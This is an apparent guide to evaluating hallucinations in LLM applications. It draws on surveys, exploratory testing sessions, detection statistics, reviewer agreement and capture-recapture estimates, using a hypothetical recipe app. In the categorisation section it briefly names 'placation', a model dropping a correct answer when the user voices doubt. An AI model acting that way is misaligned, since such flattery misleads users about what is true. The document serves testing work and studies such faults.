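Teams must agree on which outputs are wrong before they can count hallucinations, and they often don't agree. One Microsoft interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times. In the survey, 29.6% of respondents said the definition of a bug was ambiguous, and 36.7% had trouble deciding what counts as a correct answer. Respondents reported both problems much less often than manual effort. The student teams also struggled to decide whether an output was incorrect or merely unexpected.

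Users and developers can judge the same response differently. A participant who worked on voice control for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about test sessions in which people thought aloud while using the system. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what they wanted. Someone who asks the recipe application for dinner and gets advice on buying feta could be just as pleased.

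Test users can also object to output that developers find acceptable. The team behind a training chatbot saw nothing wrong with its tone until a test user, a younger Black woman, found it patronising.

User satisfaction is some evidence that an answer was relevant or well put, but very little evidence that it was true. The user who enjoys the feta advice might also be happy with the false claim that rice keeps for three days on the counter. Arguments about what counts as a bug are therefore mostly about off-prompt output and how strictly to read the request. A factual error is still an error even if everyone likes the answer, though a team may disagree about how much it matters. One participant said that in a product that writes up clinical conversations, a single wrong word can negate the entire report.

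Colleagues can also use the same word for different things. A participant who worked on case management software called a meeting to find out what everyone meant by "evaluation", and learned that the designers and product managers meant user experience while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's own documents support the answer. Product managers could understand the term, and it was the option people rejected least.

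A compromise like this determines which faults the team will find. If the recipe application's developers check only whether the ingredients come from the user's list, they will catch an invented ingredient such as the chicken but miss an irrelevant answer about feta. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development*, an account of how the company's engineers evaluate generated output, recommends agreeing on goals before release and appointing a decision-maker. The decision-maker can settle disagreements but may still choose the wrong thing to measure.

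### How far automation has spread

In several surveys from 2025 and 2026, developers reported how they evaluate output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. The study received 306 survey responses and focused on 86 systems that were in use or being piloted, but only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. The abstract reports that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who used human evaluation, whether or not they relied on it most. With 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random.

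LangChain, which publishes *State of Agent Engineering*, sells tools for building and evaluating LLM applications, and the report's figures cover only organisations that already run evaluations. DataTalks.Club's community survey, *AI Engineering & LLMs*, reports that 31% of respondents do not evaluate output systematically. The survey gives no sample size, and its percentages on this question could come from just 29 answers.

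In mid-2026, Yaron (2026) presented the most recent of these surveys in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*. The survey had 1,048 respondents, about 68% of them at organisations with fewer than 100 people.

| Survey | Period | Human checking | Model judges | Other automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 2025 | 74% | 52% | 42% (rule-based) |
| LangChain | Late 2025 | 59.8% | 53.3% | Limited use of scores such as ROUGE |
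| DataTalks.Club | 2025–2026 | 38% | No separate figure | 17% (any automated evaluation) |
| Yaron | Mid-2026 | 61% | 41% | 36% (unit or integration tests) |

Human checking ranks first in every row. The numbers do not show whether automation is growing, because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. Yaron's 41% for model judges is lower than the 50.6% at Microsoft in 2024, more likely because Yaron's sample was full of small companies than because use declined. The 41% is also much higher than the three out of 19 interviewees in early 2025, but that difference is equally unreliable as evidence of rapid growth.

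In the survey that Yaron presented, 61% of respondents name hallucinations as the area where agents fail or frustrate them most. Yet only 37% monitor hallucinations or incorrect outputs in production, and 11% have no formal evaluation process. These figures come from the investment firm Amplify Partners' own write-up of the survey, *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026).

In 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. At some of these teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets experts find false responses that the judge scored highly, which would otherwise go unreviewed.

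### Stopgap or necessary adaptation

People disagree about whether better tools will replace this informal checking. Nahar and colleagues list manual testing as a challenge because it is labour-intensive and inefficient, and note that some teams skip automation to move quickly and later regret it. The company Mozilla.ai heard the same frustration from software engineers and argues in *AIssert* that applications built on language models need unit, integration and end-to-end tests like any other software. Its tool of the same name lets a developer describe the format of an application's requests in a short file, then runs an automatic scan for problems, including hallucinations, using the existing testing library Giskard. Mozilla.ai demonstrates the tool on a storytelling game but does not report how many hallucinations it finds or misses.

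Van der Maden and colleagues think informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to how language models work, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. They point out that practitioners in earlier studies relied on manual inspection too, including one from before the current generation of language models. They offer four explanations:

- Developers adapt general-purpose models to specific products, and a good score on a public benchmark says little about a specific product.
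- Outputs vary from run to run, and users can legitimately disagree about which are good.
- Familiar scores often fail to match users' experience or to show a team what to fix.
- Learning a new evaluation tool can cost more time than it saves.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The failure of public benchmarks is a reason for teams to write their own tests, and five of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies had built their own benchmarks. People who see informal checking as a stopgap expect new tools to improve, which would make them easier to learn. The persistence of informal checking is weak evidence too, since teams may keep reading output by hand simply because it is easy to start.

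The argument that users disagree is stronger, but it applies better to some faults than others. No program can settle whether a story is engaging, since readers differ. But a program could check every generated recipe for walnuts, so a team need not rely on its own impressions for that. Nahar and colleagues found that some teams at Microsoft likewise asked a language model to judge whether generated code had correct syntax, although ordinary software can check that exactly.

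Eleven of the 19 interviewees described trying to turn informal methods into something reusable, but most had not got as far as they hoped. Van der Maden and colleagues welcome these attempts, and claim only that informal checks may be needed in some contexts. Pan and colleagues similarly think human review could last as a deliberate part of a system's design. They make an exception for programs that write code, because compilers and existing tests can quickly show whether the code works.

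Neither advocates of informal checks nor those of automated ones have measured which find more hallucinations, so the dispute rests on what practitioners report and prefer. A team can use each kind of check for a different purpose. Airbnb's engineers choose what to measure based on errors they have observed, then test for those errors continuously. They prefer three to five carefully calibrated model judges, each assessing one aspect of correctness, to 20 or 30 unreliable ones.

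In the recipe application, a tester who knows about food safety might notice the advice to keep leftover rice on the counter for three days during an informal session. The developer could then save a set of requests that mention leftover rice and add a check that flags any advice to keep it on the counter. The check can run after every change to the prompt or the model without anyone reading those recipes. It won't catch a recipe that undercooks kidney beans, which can also make people ill, so the developer would need to add another check once somebody notices that error.

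## Exploratory testing by hand

A tester who spots bad advice about rice in an informal session may not be able to reproduce it. One student in the study by Magalhaes and colleagues reported that faults in the model's responses were hard for another person to reproduce. Exploratory testing keeps most of the freedom of an informal session but adds a goal and a record that other people can use.

Suppose the recipe application advises keeping cooked rice on the counter. An ad hoc tester might ask about rice again, mention the advice to a colleague or forget about it. A scripted tester marks the case as failed, if the script covers storage advice, and moves on to the next input. An exploratory tester looking for unsafe advice skips the next planned input and asks about leftover rice, then leftover pasta, to find out how far the fault extends.

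Scripts are better for comparing two versions of an application because the inputs stay the same. Teams can also combine scripted and exploratory testing. Magalhaes and colleagues found scripted scenarios inside longer exploratory sessions, and one student's team wrote a test plan for its exploratory tests so that others could reproduce them.

### Charters and session sheets

Testers usually organise this work into sessions, a method that predates language models. *Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000) describes how Bach and his brother James used it to keep track of a team of exploratory testers. Each session was an uninterrupted block of about 90 minutes. It had a charter, which briefly stated what to test or which problems to look for, and produced a written report called a session sheet. Testers could leave the charter if they found something important, but they recorded how much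 of their time they spent on it. The UK government guidance *Exploratory testing* also recommends a time limit, because unscripted testing can easily drift.

The session sheet separates bugs from issues. In Bach's sample sheet for a mapping program, one bug was that the program asked for a CD that was already in the drive. One issue was that the tester didn't know which details the map should show at each zoom level, which is a small example of the oracle problem. With generated text, the list of issues will probably be long, and somebody other than the tester may have to settle them.

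After each session, the tester reviews the sheet with a manager. When Bach's team tried dropping these reviews, the sheets became poor and the statistics drawn from them became meaningless. He warned that a smooth talker could fool the manager, and wrote that the team still had a lot to learn about how the method compared with traditional ones. His article supports using session sheets to keep track of testing, but it doesn't show that they help anyone find more faults.

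Training for testers now applies the method to language models. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, expanded its *CTAI Syllabus* to cover generative AI in v2.0, dated April 2026. In one exercise, students explore a language model using a session sheet and a debriefing. They ask the model for test cases based on boundary value analysis, a technique that picks inputs at the edges of a permitted range. Its rules largely determine the right answer, so the test cases are easier to mark than a recipe.

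Testers of generated text also have to record more than Bach's testers did. ISTQB describes an "input explosion problem" in which the output depends on the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, settings such as temperature, and the earlier conversation. The model can also change, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists version drift among 15 failure modes of applications built on language models. A useful record therefore contains the full prompt, any retrieved documents, the model's name and version, the settings, the date and the complete output, most of which a screenshot of the output would leave out.

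### A session on the recipe application

A tester could run the following hypothetical session in an afternoon. Its charter is "Explore requests with missing, false or conflicting details. Look for invented ingredients and unsafe advice."

The tester begins with the ordinary request for a recipe with eggs, spinach, feta and rice, without nuts. The application returns spinach fried rice, which looks fine at first glance. The tester then reads it one claim at a time:

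- "Serves two." The user gave no quantities, so the application has assumed them.
- "Crumble the feta over the top." Feta is on the list.
- "Use cold rice, which fries better than fresh." The tester isn't sure, looks it up and finds that cooks recommend it.
- "Cooked rice keeps on the counter for three days." The tester doubts this as well, and food safety guidance contradicts it.

To see whether the fault recurs, the tester sends the same request ten times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The counter advice appears in three of the ten recipes. The tester then changes "rice" to "leftover rice", and the advice appears in eight of ten. The difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time even if the wording had no effect. The tester runs each version ten more times, which brings the totals to 5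 in 20 and 15 in 20. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

Next the tester replaces the rice with leftover pasta, and ten recipes contain no bad storage advice. The fault seems to be specific to rice, though ten runs can't rule out a rarer problem with pasta. Changing one thing at a time is slow, but a tester who changed the ingredient, the wording and the temperature together would not know which mattered. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend making repairs one at a time and recording each change, its date and its effect.

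The rest of the session uses inputs that are likely to provoke invention.

| Kind of input | Example | Likely fault | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Use what's in my photo", with no photo attached | A recipe based on an imaginary photo | A request for the photo |
| False premise | "How long should the chicken rest?", about a recipe without chicken | A resting time | A note that the recipe has no chicken |
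| Conflicting constraints | "A vegan dish that uses all four ingredients" | An omelette labelled vegan | A note that eggs and feta aren't vegan |
| Rare subject | "A traditional dish of the Livonians", a small people of the Latvian coast | An invented dish with an invented history | A dish the tester can trace, or an admission of uncertainty |
| Long conversation | Nuts excluded at the start, dessert requested 20 messages later | Almond cake | A dessert without nuts |
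| Request outside the purpose | "I take warfarin. How much less should I take with this much spinach?" | A dose | Advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist |

Most of these inputs leave a gap that a plausible sentence can fill, or contain a false statement that the model can accept. Michael Bolton gives a real example of a false premise in DevelopSense's *Experience Report What Number Is This* (2025). He showed ChatGPT a diagram and asked "What number is this?" A person would probably have pointed out that it wasn't a number and asked why he wanted to know. Bolton classed ChatGPT's reply as "incuriosity", his term for a model failing to ask for clarification.

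People who try out models informally use similar variations. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) found that these testers differ in how much they leave unstated and how tightly they constrain the answer. Someone testing recipe requests can adjust both gradually. "Dinner, please" leaves almost everything open, while "dinner for three in 12 minutes using one pan and no oil" may rule out every good recipe.

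Long conversations need separate testing because a fault may not appear in the first few messages. Vinay's failure modes include "context-boundary degradation", and ISTQB describes dialogues of 15 to 20 turns in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Red teamers often act as attackers, but ISTQB also uses the term for finding unsafe advice under ordinary use. This second kind of red teaming overlaps with exploratory testing, and the warfarin question could belong to either.

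An abbreviated sheet for the session might look like this:

```text
CHARTER  Explore requests with missing, false or conflicting
         details. Look for invented ingredients and unsafe advice.
SETUP    Model name and version, temperature 0.7, instructions v14
TIME     90 minutes: 60% testing, 30% investigating, 10% setup
         85% on charter, 15% on other problems

BUG 1    Input: "eggs, spinach, feta, leftover rice; no nuts"
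         Output: "Cooked rice keeps on the counter for three days."
         Recurs in 15 of 20 runs (5 of 20 with "rice")
         Conflicts with food safety guidance
         Full outputs: rice_runs.txt

ISSUE 1  User gave no quantities. Should the application ask?
```

### Judging an answer without an expected one

The tester never had a correct recipe, so each verdict came from a comparison with something else. On DevelopSense, Bolton lists the comparisons that he and James Bach have seen testers use, under the mnemonic FEW HICCUPPS. The letters stand for familiarity, explainability, world, history, image, comparable products, claims, user desires, product, purpose, and statutes and standards. Most name something the product should be consistent with, but familiarity means that the product should not resemble problems the tester has seen before.

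Comparing the output with the user's input and request requires the least knowledge and is enough to catch the unlisted chicken and the shopping advice. Parts of an output can also contradict each other, for example if the ingredient list has two eggs and the first step uses three.

Testers can settle some doubtful cases by checking what the company has promised. Unlisted butter is a fault if the application's website advertises recipes that use only what the customer has at home, but it is at least debatable if the company tells customers there to expect a few basics such as oil and salt. Bolton calls this consistency with claims. The claims include written specifications and what important people have said about the product in meetings.

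Testers have to compare the rice advice with the world, and they can misjudge it if their own knowledge is wrong. A tester who has never made fried rice might report the advice to use cold rice as a bug, and Bolton notes that a tester can learn something true from a product. Testers can guard against this mistake by looking up the claim in a source that doesn't depend on the model. A search may not settle whether the Livonian dish exists, since it could find nothing either because the dish is invented or because nobody has written about it online.

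The application's purpose matters most in judging answers to the warfarin question. Spinach is high in vitamin K, which can interfere with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An answer that explained this correctly would still be a serious fault if it also suggested a dose, because a recipe application should not adjust anyone's medication.

The tester can also compare the output with an answer from a second run, an earlier version or a different application. If rice can stay on the counter for three days according to one recipe but must be refrigerated within an hour according to another, at least one recipe is wrong, and the tester knows to check the storage advice. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because both may contain the same mistake.

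Bolton treats an inconsistency as a reason to suspect a problem and leaves people to decide whether it matters. He advises testers to name the comparison in their reports, because "this recipe contains almonds and the user excluded nuts" is much harder to dismiss than "this recipe feels off."

### From notes to test cases

After a few sessions a team may have a hundred notes, many of which describe the same fault in different words. Rereading them before every release would take too long. Sorting them into categories shows which faults recur and which deserve a permanent test.

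A team can start with existing categories, such as the 18 "syndromes" of language models that Bolton and James Bach list on DevelopSense. "Hallucination", which they define as inventing facts or making reckless assumptions, would cover the chicken. "Incorrectness" covers the rice, and "non-responsiveness" covers the shopping advice about feta. The list can also suggest new tests. "Placation" means that a model changes its answer as soon as the user expresses doubt, so a tester can reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the model changes it.

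DevelopSense's *Response to Testing Bolt on AI* (2023) describes how the list came from reviewing a ChatGPT conversation prompt by prompt, then experimenting on the patterns the review revealed. The categories can go out of date. In May 2024, Bolton removed "blindness", the inability to handle pictures, after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Bolton acknowledges that a borrowed list can also narrow a tester's attention to familiar problems.

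Itzhak and colleagues built categories from the notes themselves. They wanted to know what people do when they "vibe-test" a model. They surveyed 51 people, recruited through social media and nearly all of them technical, and collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, videos and news articles. They then processed the comparisons in steps that a development team could copy:

1. They extracted each separate test, with its input and the tester's stated reasons for the verdict. Language models did the first pass, and the researchers checked the results by hand.
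2. They labelled each test with its task, the models compared and the criteria used.
3. They merged labels that meant the same thing. "Answer Clarity" and "Clear Output", for instance, both became "Clarity". Language models proposed groupings, while the researchers made their own lists separately and then reconciled the two.
4. They fixed the final list and labelled all the tests again.

This produced seven categories for what people put into a test and 11 for how they judged the output. Relabelling everything at the end matters because the sorter chose the early labels before seeing all the notes. In the recipe application, the team might label "added chicken", "assumed I have butter" and "made up a spice" as "unlisted ingredient". They might notice only at the fiftieth note that butter needs its own category, because many users wouldn't mind that assumption.

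Researchers who study model errors often sort them in similar ways. For *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), annotators treated each failure as a card, grouped similar cards and revised the groups until they agreed. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five language models to propose labels independently, then merged the labels. Using several people or models reduces the influence of any one of them, although models trained on similar text may share tendencies.

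Developers can sort the same failures in different ways, and no procedure identifies a single correct set of categories. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failures people observe from the categories they choose, the underlying failure modes, and the fixes. A team could put all bad storage advice into one category or create a separate one for rice, which would change the number of "kinds of failure" without any change in the application. The fixes may not match the categories. For example, giving the model a food safety guide might reduce both bad storage advice and instructions that leave beans undercooked, even though the team had put them in separate categories.

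The team makes a category repeatable by turning it into a saved test. A test for "unsafe storage advice" could contain 20 requests that mention leftovers, the settings to use, the number of runs for each request, and a rule for failing an output. It should also name the source behind the rule so that later testers can check it. One participant in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first listing what must never happen and then tying every test to a requirement. This can produce a test for a dangerous fault before anyone has observed it.

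For coding problems, Itzhak and colleagues automated the step from categories to tests. Their program took a short description of a user, rewrote standard problems to suit that user, and had language models judge which of two answers the user would prefer. On one set of problems, with answers judged from a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording, 6% with neutral rewording, and 77% with the personalised wording.

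This is good evidence that a saved prompt should resemble what real users write. A tester's tidy "eggs, spinach, feta, rice; exclude nuts" may get different results from "got some eggs and old rice, kid can't have nuts, help". The study is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the researchers chose coding problems that ready-made tests could check and left out tasks where correctness is hard to verify. Agreement between human and model judges on the personalised prompts was also low and inconclusive.

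Saved examples also become outdated. James Bach writes on his blog Satisfice that he and Bolton avoided specific examples in a book chapter on AI because such examples would soon be obsolete. A team can keep the category and replace the requests once every model passes them easily.

### How many clean trials are enough

In the same post Bach calls demonstrations of generative AI "nearly worthless". Simple arithmetic shows why a few good outputs prove so little.

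If a fault affects 2% of an application's outputs, the probability of seeing it at least once in 50 independent random trials is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. More than a third of testers who each read 50 recipes would therefore miss it.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of seeing no faults in 50 outputs is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At any higher rate, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of 50 outputs would be free of faults, so statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound for a tester who has seen none. The true rate may be far lower, but 50 outputs are too few to show that.

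The tester needs 299 tests to get the bound down to 1%, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. ISTQB gives the same number for a requirement of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, and all 299 tests must pass.

| Random trials | Chance of seeing a 2% fault at least once | 95% upper bound on the fault rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
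| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

At two minutes each, 299 recipes take about ten hours to read, or nearly seven of Bach's 90-minute sessions. His testers averaged about two sessions a day. If the team finds even one fault in the 299 recipes, it can no longer claim the 1% bound. A plan that allows one fault needs 473 recipes for the same bound, and the team has to choose that plan before it starts, because extending the test after every failure would overstate the confidence.

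These bounds assume that every trial is an independent random draw from the outputs users will get. Inputs in an exploratory session don't meet that assumption, because the tester picked them for being difficult. If 10 of 50 provocative requests produce a fault, it doesn't follow that 20% of customers will see one. If none of the 50 produces a fault, the 5.8% bound still doesn't apply, because the tester may not have thought to ask about leftover rice, while customers ask about it every day.

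Picking inputs is still the better way to find a fault. Suppose one real request in 200 mentions leftover rice, and 60% of the answers to those requests contain the dangerous advice, so 0.3% of all recipes contain it. A tester who thinks to ask about leftover rice has an 84% chance of seeing the fault within two tries. A tester who reads 50 random recipes has a 14% chance, and would need to read 998 for a 95% chance. But testers need a random sample to estimate how often the fault occurs in real use.

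Repeating one request gives a valid bound on the failure rate for that request only. After 299 clean runs of the eggs-and-spinach request, a tester can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those settings, but has learned little about requests for lentil soup. Messages from the same conversation are not independent trials, because a mistake in one can carry over into later ones. Drawing whole conversations at random, with no more than one from each user, is safer.

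Before launch, a team has no real requests to sample, so it has to run a small trial release or guess what people will ask. After launch, it can sample from its logs if privacy rules allow. That sample represents only the period and model version it came from, so the team needs a new one when the model changes.

These calculations also hold only if the tester notices every fault. If a tester recognises only half of the faulty recipes, a fault present in 2% of them is as hard to find as a 1% fault, and the chance of catching it in 50 random trials drops from 64% to 39%. If the tester then found no faults in 50 trials, the upper bound on the true rate would be nearly 12%.

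## How reliably people recognise hallucinations

A tester who recognises only half of the faulty recipes may be better than average. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

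The study covered only four faults, and it counted edits, so a physician who noticed an error but thought it harmless would count as having missed it. The physicians were also answering patients rather than looking for mistakes, and a tester with a charter about unsafe advice would probably catch more than a third. But they were qualified people reading about their own field, and most teams can't find reviewers that qualified to check a recipe.

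Reviewers catch errors more reliably in some kinds of text than in others. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. These errors are probably easier to notice because a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, while a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence.

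According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to detect because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, if a recipe doesn't mention putting leftover rice in the fridge, there is no false sentence for the reader to spot.

Experience helps somewhat. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. A single fault is very little evidence by itself.

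*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading a mammogram differs from reading a recipe, and the AI product was simulated, but a reviewer of generated text also sees a finished answer before forming their own.

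### What untrained readers notice

Most users of a recipe application have no relevant expertise. Mahjabin Nahar of Pennsylvania State University (a different Nahar from the one who led the Microsoft survey) has led three experiments in which members of the public rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each question, the researchers had models write a true answer and at least one false one, so differences in topic couldn't explain differences in ratings.

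*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used two degrees of falsehood and analysed ratings from 560 people, who each judged nine answers. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran a search themselves.

| Help with checking | True answers | Slightly false | Clearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
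| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without help, people rated slightly false answers only about a third of a point below true ones, and clearly false answers in the middle of the scale. Search results lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer. But slightly false answers still averaged above the midpoint, even though about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, so people evidently did not always compare the answers with the search results.

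Newer models have not much changed how well people recognise hallucinations. In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*). On average, people rated true answers 0.82 points higher than false ones. The gap was narrower among people who strongly dislike uncertainty (0.72) than among those who tolerate it well (0.93).

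These averages don't show what share of people detected the false answers. A mean of 3 could come from a group in which everyone chose 3, or from one in which half were certain the answer was true and half were certain it was false. The false answers were also produced deliberately, and those a model produces by accident may be easier or harder to spot. The 2026 paper cites one experiment closer to ordinary use, in which an AI persona invented answers to questions that had no answer. Users accepted the invented answer more than half the time.

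Asking people about their own experience can't show how reliably they recognise hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, 58% described poor content as the main giveaway. People can only report the hallucinations they noticed, so a survey like this will tend to make hallucinations look more obvious than they are. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

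### Warnings, sources and tone

A warning label is one of the simplest things a developer can add, and it seems to help a little. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people each rated 18 answers from GPT-3.5, now an old model. Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer saying that responses might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered the ratings of false answers without significantly affecting those of true ones. This is encouraging because a warning could easily have made people suspicious of every answer.

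The warning had only a small effect, however. It scored 0.02 on the paper's measure of effect size, which runs from 0 to 1, while the degree of falsehood scored 0.59. Participants also saw the warning for only about a quarter of an hour, and people who have seen it under every recipe for a year may no longer read it.

Showing sources can make people better or worse at recognising hallucinations. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but lost that trust if they checked the references. The search results in the 2025 experiment didn't make false answers more convincing, presumably because most of the results contained the correct answer. In the recipe application, a link to a food safety page is likely to help if the user reads the page, but to do harm if the user only sees the link.

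Fluent and confident text also leads users to overestimate how reliable a model is, according to Ryser and colleagues. Conversely, a study cited in the paper on the 2026 experiment found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in an answer and their reliance on it. Neither finding is about how well readers can tell true statements from false ones. Hedging helps with that only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If it hedged every sentence, readers would trust all of them less.

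People also inferred little from a system's general caution. In the 2026 experiment, some participants used a system that sometimes declined to answer. They rated the answers it did give no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

### Spotting errors versus spotting machines

Much of the research on whether people can "detect" AI text measures whether they can tell that a machine wrote it, not whether they can recognise hallucinations. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which healthcare professionals tried to identify the source of 20 replies to patients, 10 by GPT-3.5 and 10 by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies but only 50% of the doctors', so part of the 73% may be a tendency to answer "machine" when in doubt. Ratings of the replies' accuracy did not differ significantly between the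 two sets.

A reader could score 100% on that task without finding a single error, and anyone who knows about food safety can reject the three-day rice advice regardless of who wrote it. Users of the recipe application already know that a model wrote the recipe, so they don't need to work out its authorship.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) offers only indirect evidence about hallucinations, because the researchers checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency to keep hallucinations out of the experiment. Participants rated short news texts on separate sliders for human or machine origin and for legitimate or fake content, and could not reliably tell machine text from human text.

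The paper's result on fatigue may still be relevant. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly defaulted to "fake". Half of the participants rated 12 texts or fewer, so the results for later texts come from a minority. The reported totals also seem inconsistent, because 1,054 participants rating at least five texts each would make at least 5,270 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

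Reviewing thirty recipes at two minutes each takes an hour, which is a reasonable point to stop, but there is no good reason to think the same number applies elsewhere. A tired reviewer who sees mostly good recipes might start passing everything instead of rejecting it. A team can test for this by placing similar known faults early and late in a batch and comparing how many its reviewers catch in each position.

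### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers don't always have outputs with known faults, so they often give the same outputs to two people and measure how much they agree. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 recipes and each flags 10 as faulty, with 5 recipes flagged by both.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **First reviewer passes** | 5 | 85 |

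The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 recipes, so their raw agreement is 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a colleague who passed all 100 without reading them would also agree with either reviewer 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

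κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each reviewer flags 10% of the recipes. If they did so at random, both would flag a recipe 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the colleague who passes everything gets.

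Careful reviewers can do much better. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (October 2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues published labels for 900 question-answer pairs. The questions came from three public datasets and the answers from three small open-weight models. One annotator labelled all 900 pairs, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of the 300 (kappa 0.808, 95% CI 0.729 to 0.879).

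The annotators' raw agreement was 90%, the same as in the recipe example, but kappa was almost twice as high because faults were more common. The first annotator marked roughly 45% of the answers as hallucinated, so chance alone would produce agreement only about half the time. When faults are rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. A team whose application fails on 2% of recipes is therefore unlikely to reach a kappa of 0.8, and a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean its reviewers are careless.

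Some material is also harder to agree on. The annotators disagreed on 14 of 99 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, but on only 6 of 102 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but people do seem likely to disagree on questions about popular misconceptions.

High agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right, since two reviewers can make the same mistake. Valjakka and colleagues don't claim that their labels are free of errors. They used the first annotator's labels throughout and did not resolve the 29 disagreements.

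### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The two recipe reviewers found 15 different faulty recipes between them. Both found 5 of these, and each found another 5 that the other missed. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faulty recipes both reviewers missed. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

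The second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 10 faults, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, then the 10 they flagged are half of the total, and the total is 20. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's faults × second reviewer's faults) / shared faults = (10 × 10) / 5 = 20

About 5 faulty recipes probably remain among the 85 that both reviewers passed. This estimate is useful before a release and requires only the two lists.

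The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers read the same outputs and worked independently. If one saw the other's flags, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.
- Every flag is a real fault. If all ten unshared flags were false alarms, there might be only 5 faults, all of them found.
- The reviewers mean the same fault. One may have flagged a recipe for its walnuts and the other for its rice.
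- Faults don't vary much in how easy they are to find.

Hallucinations are quite likely to violate the last assumption. Suppose there are 6 glaring faults, such as chicken in the first line, which each reviewer catches nine times in ten, and 46 subtle ones, which each reviewer catches one time in ten. On average, each reviewer would flag 10 recipes and they would have about 5 in common, exactly as before. The formula would still give about 20 faults, but the true number would be 52.

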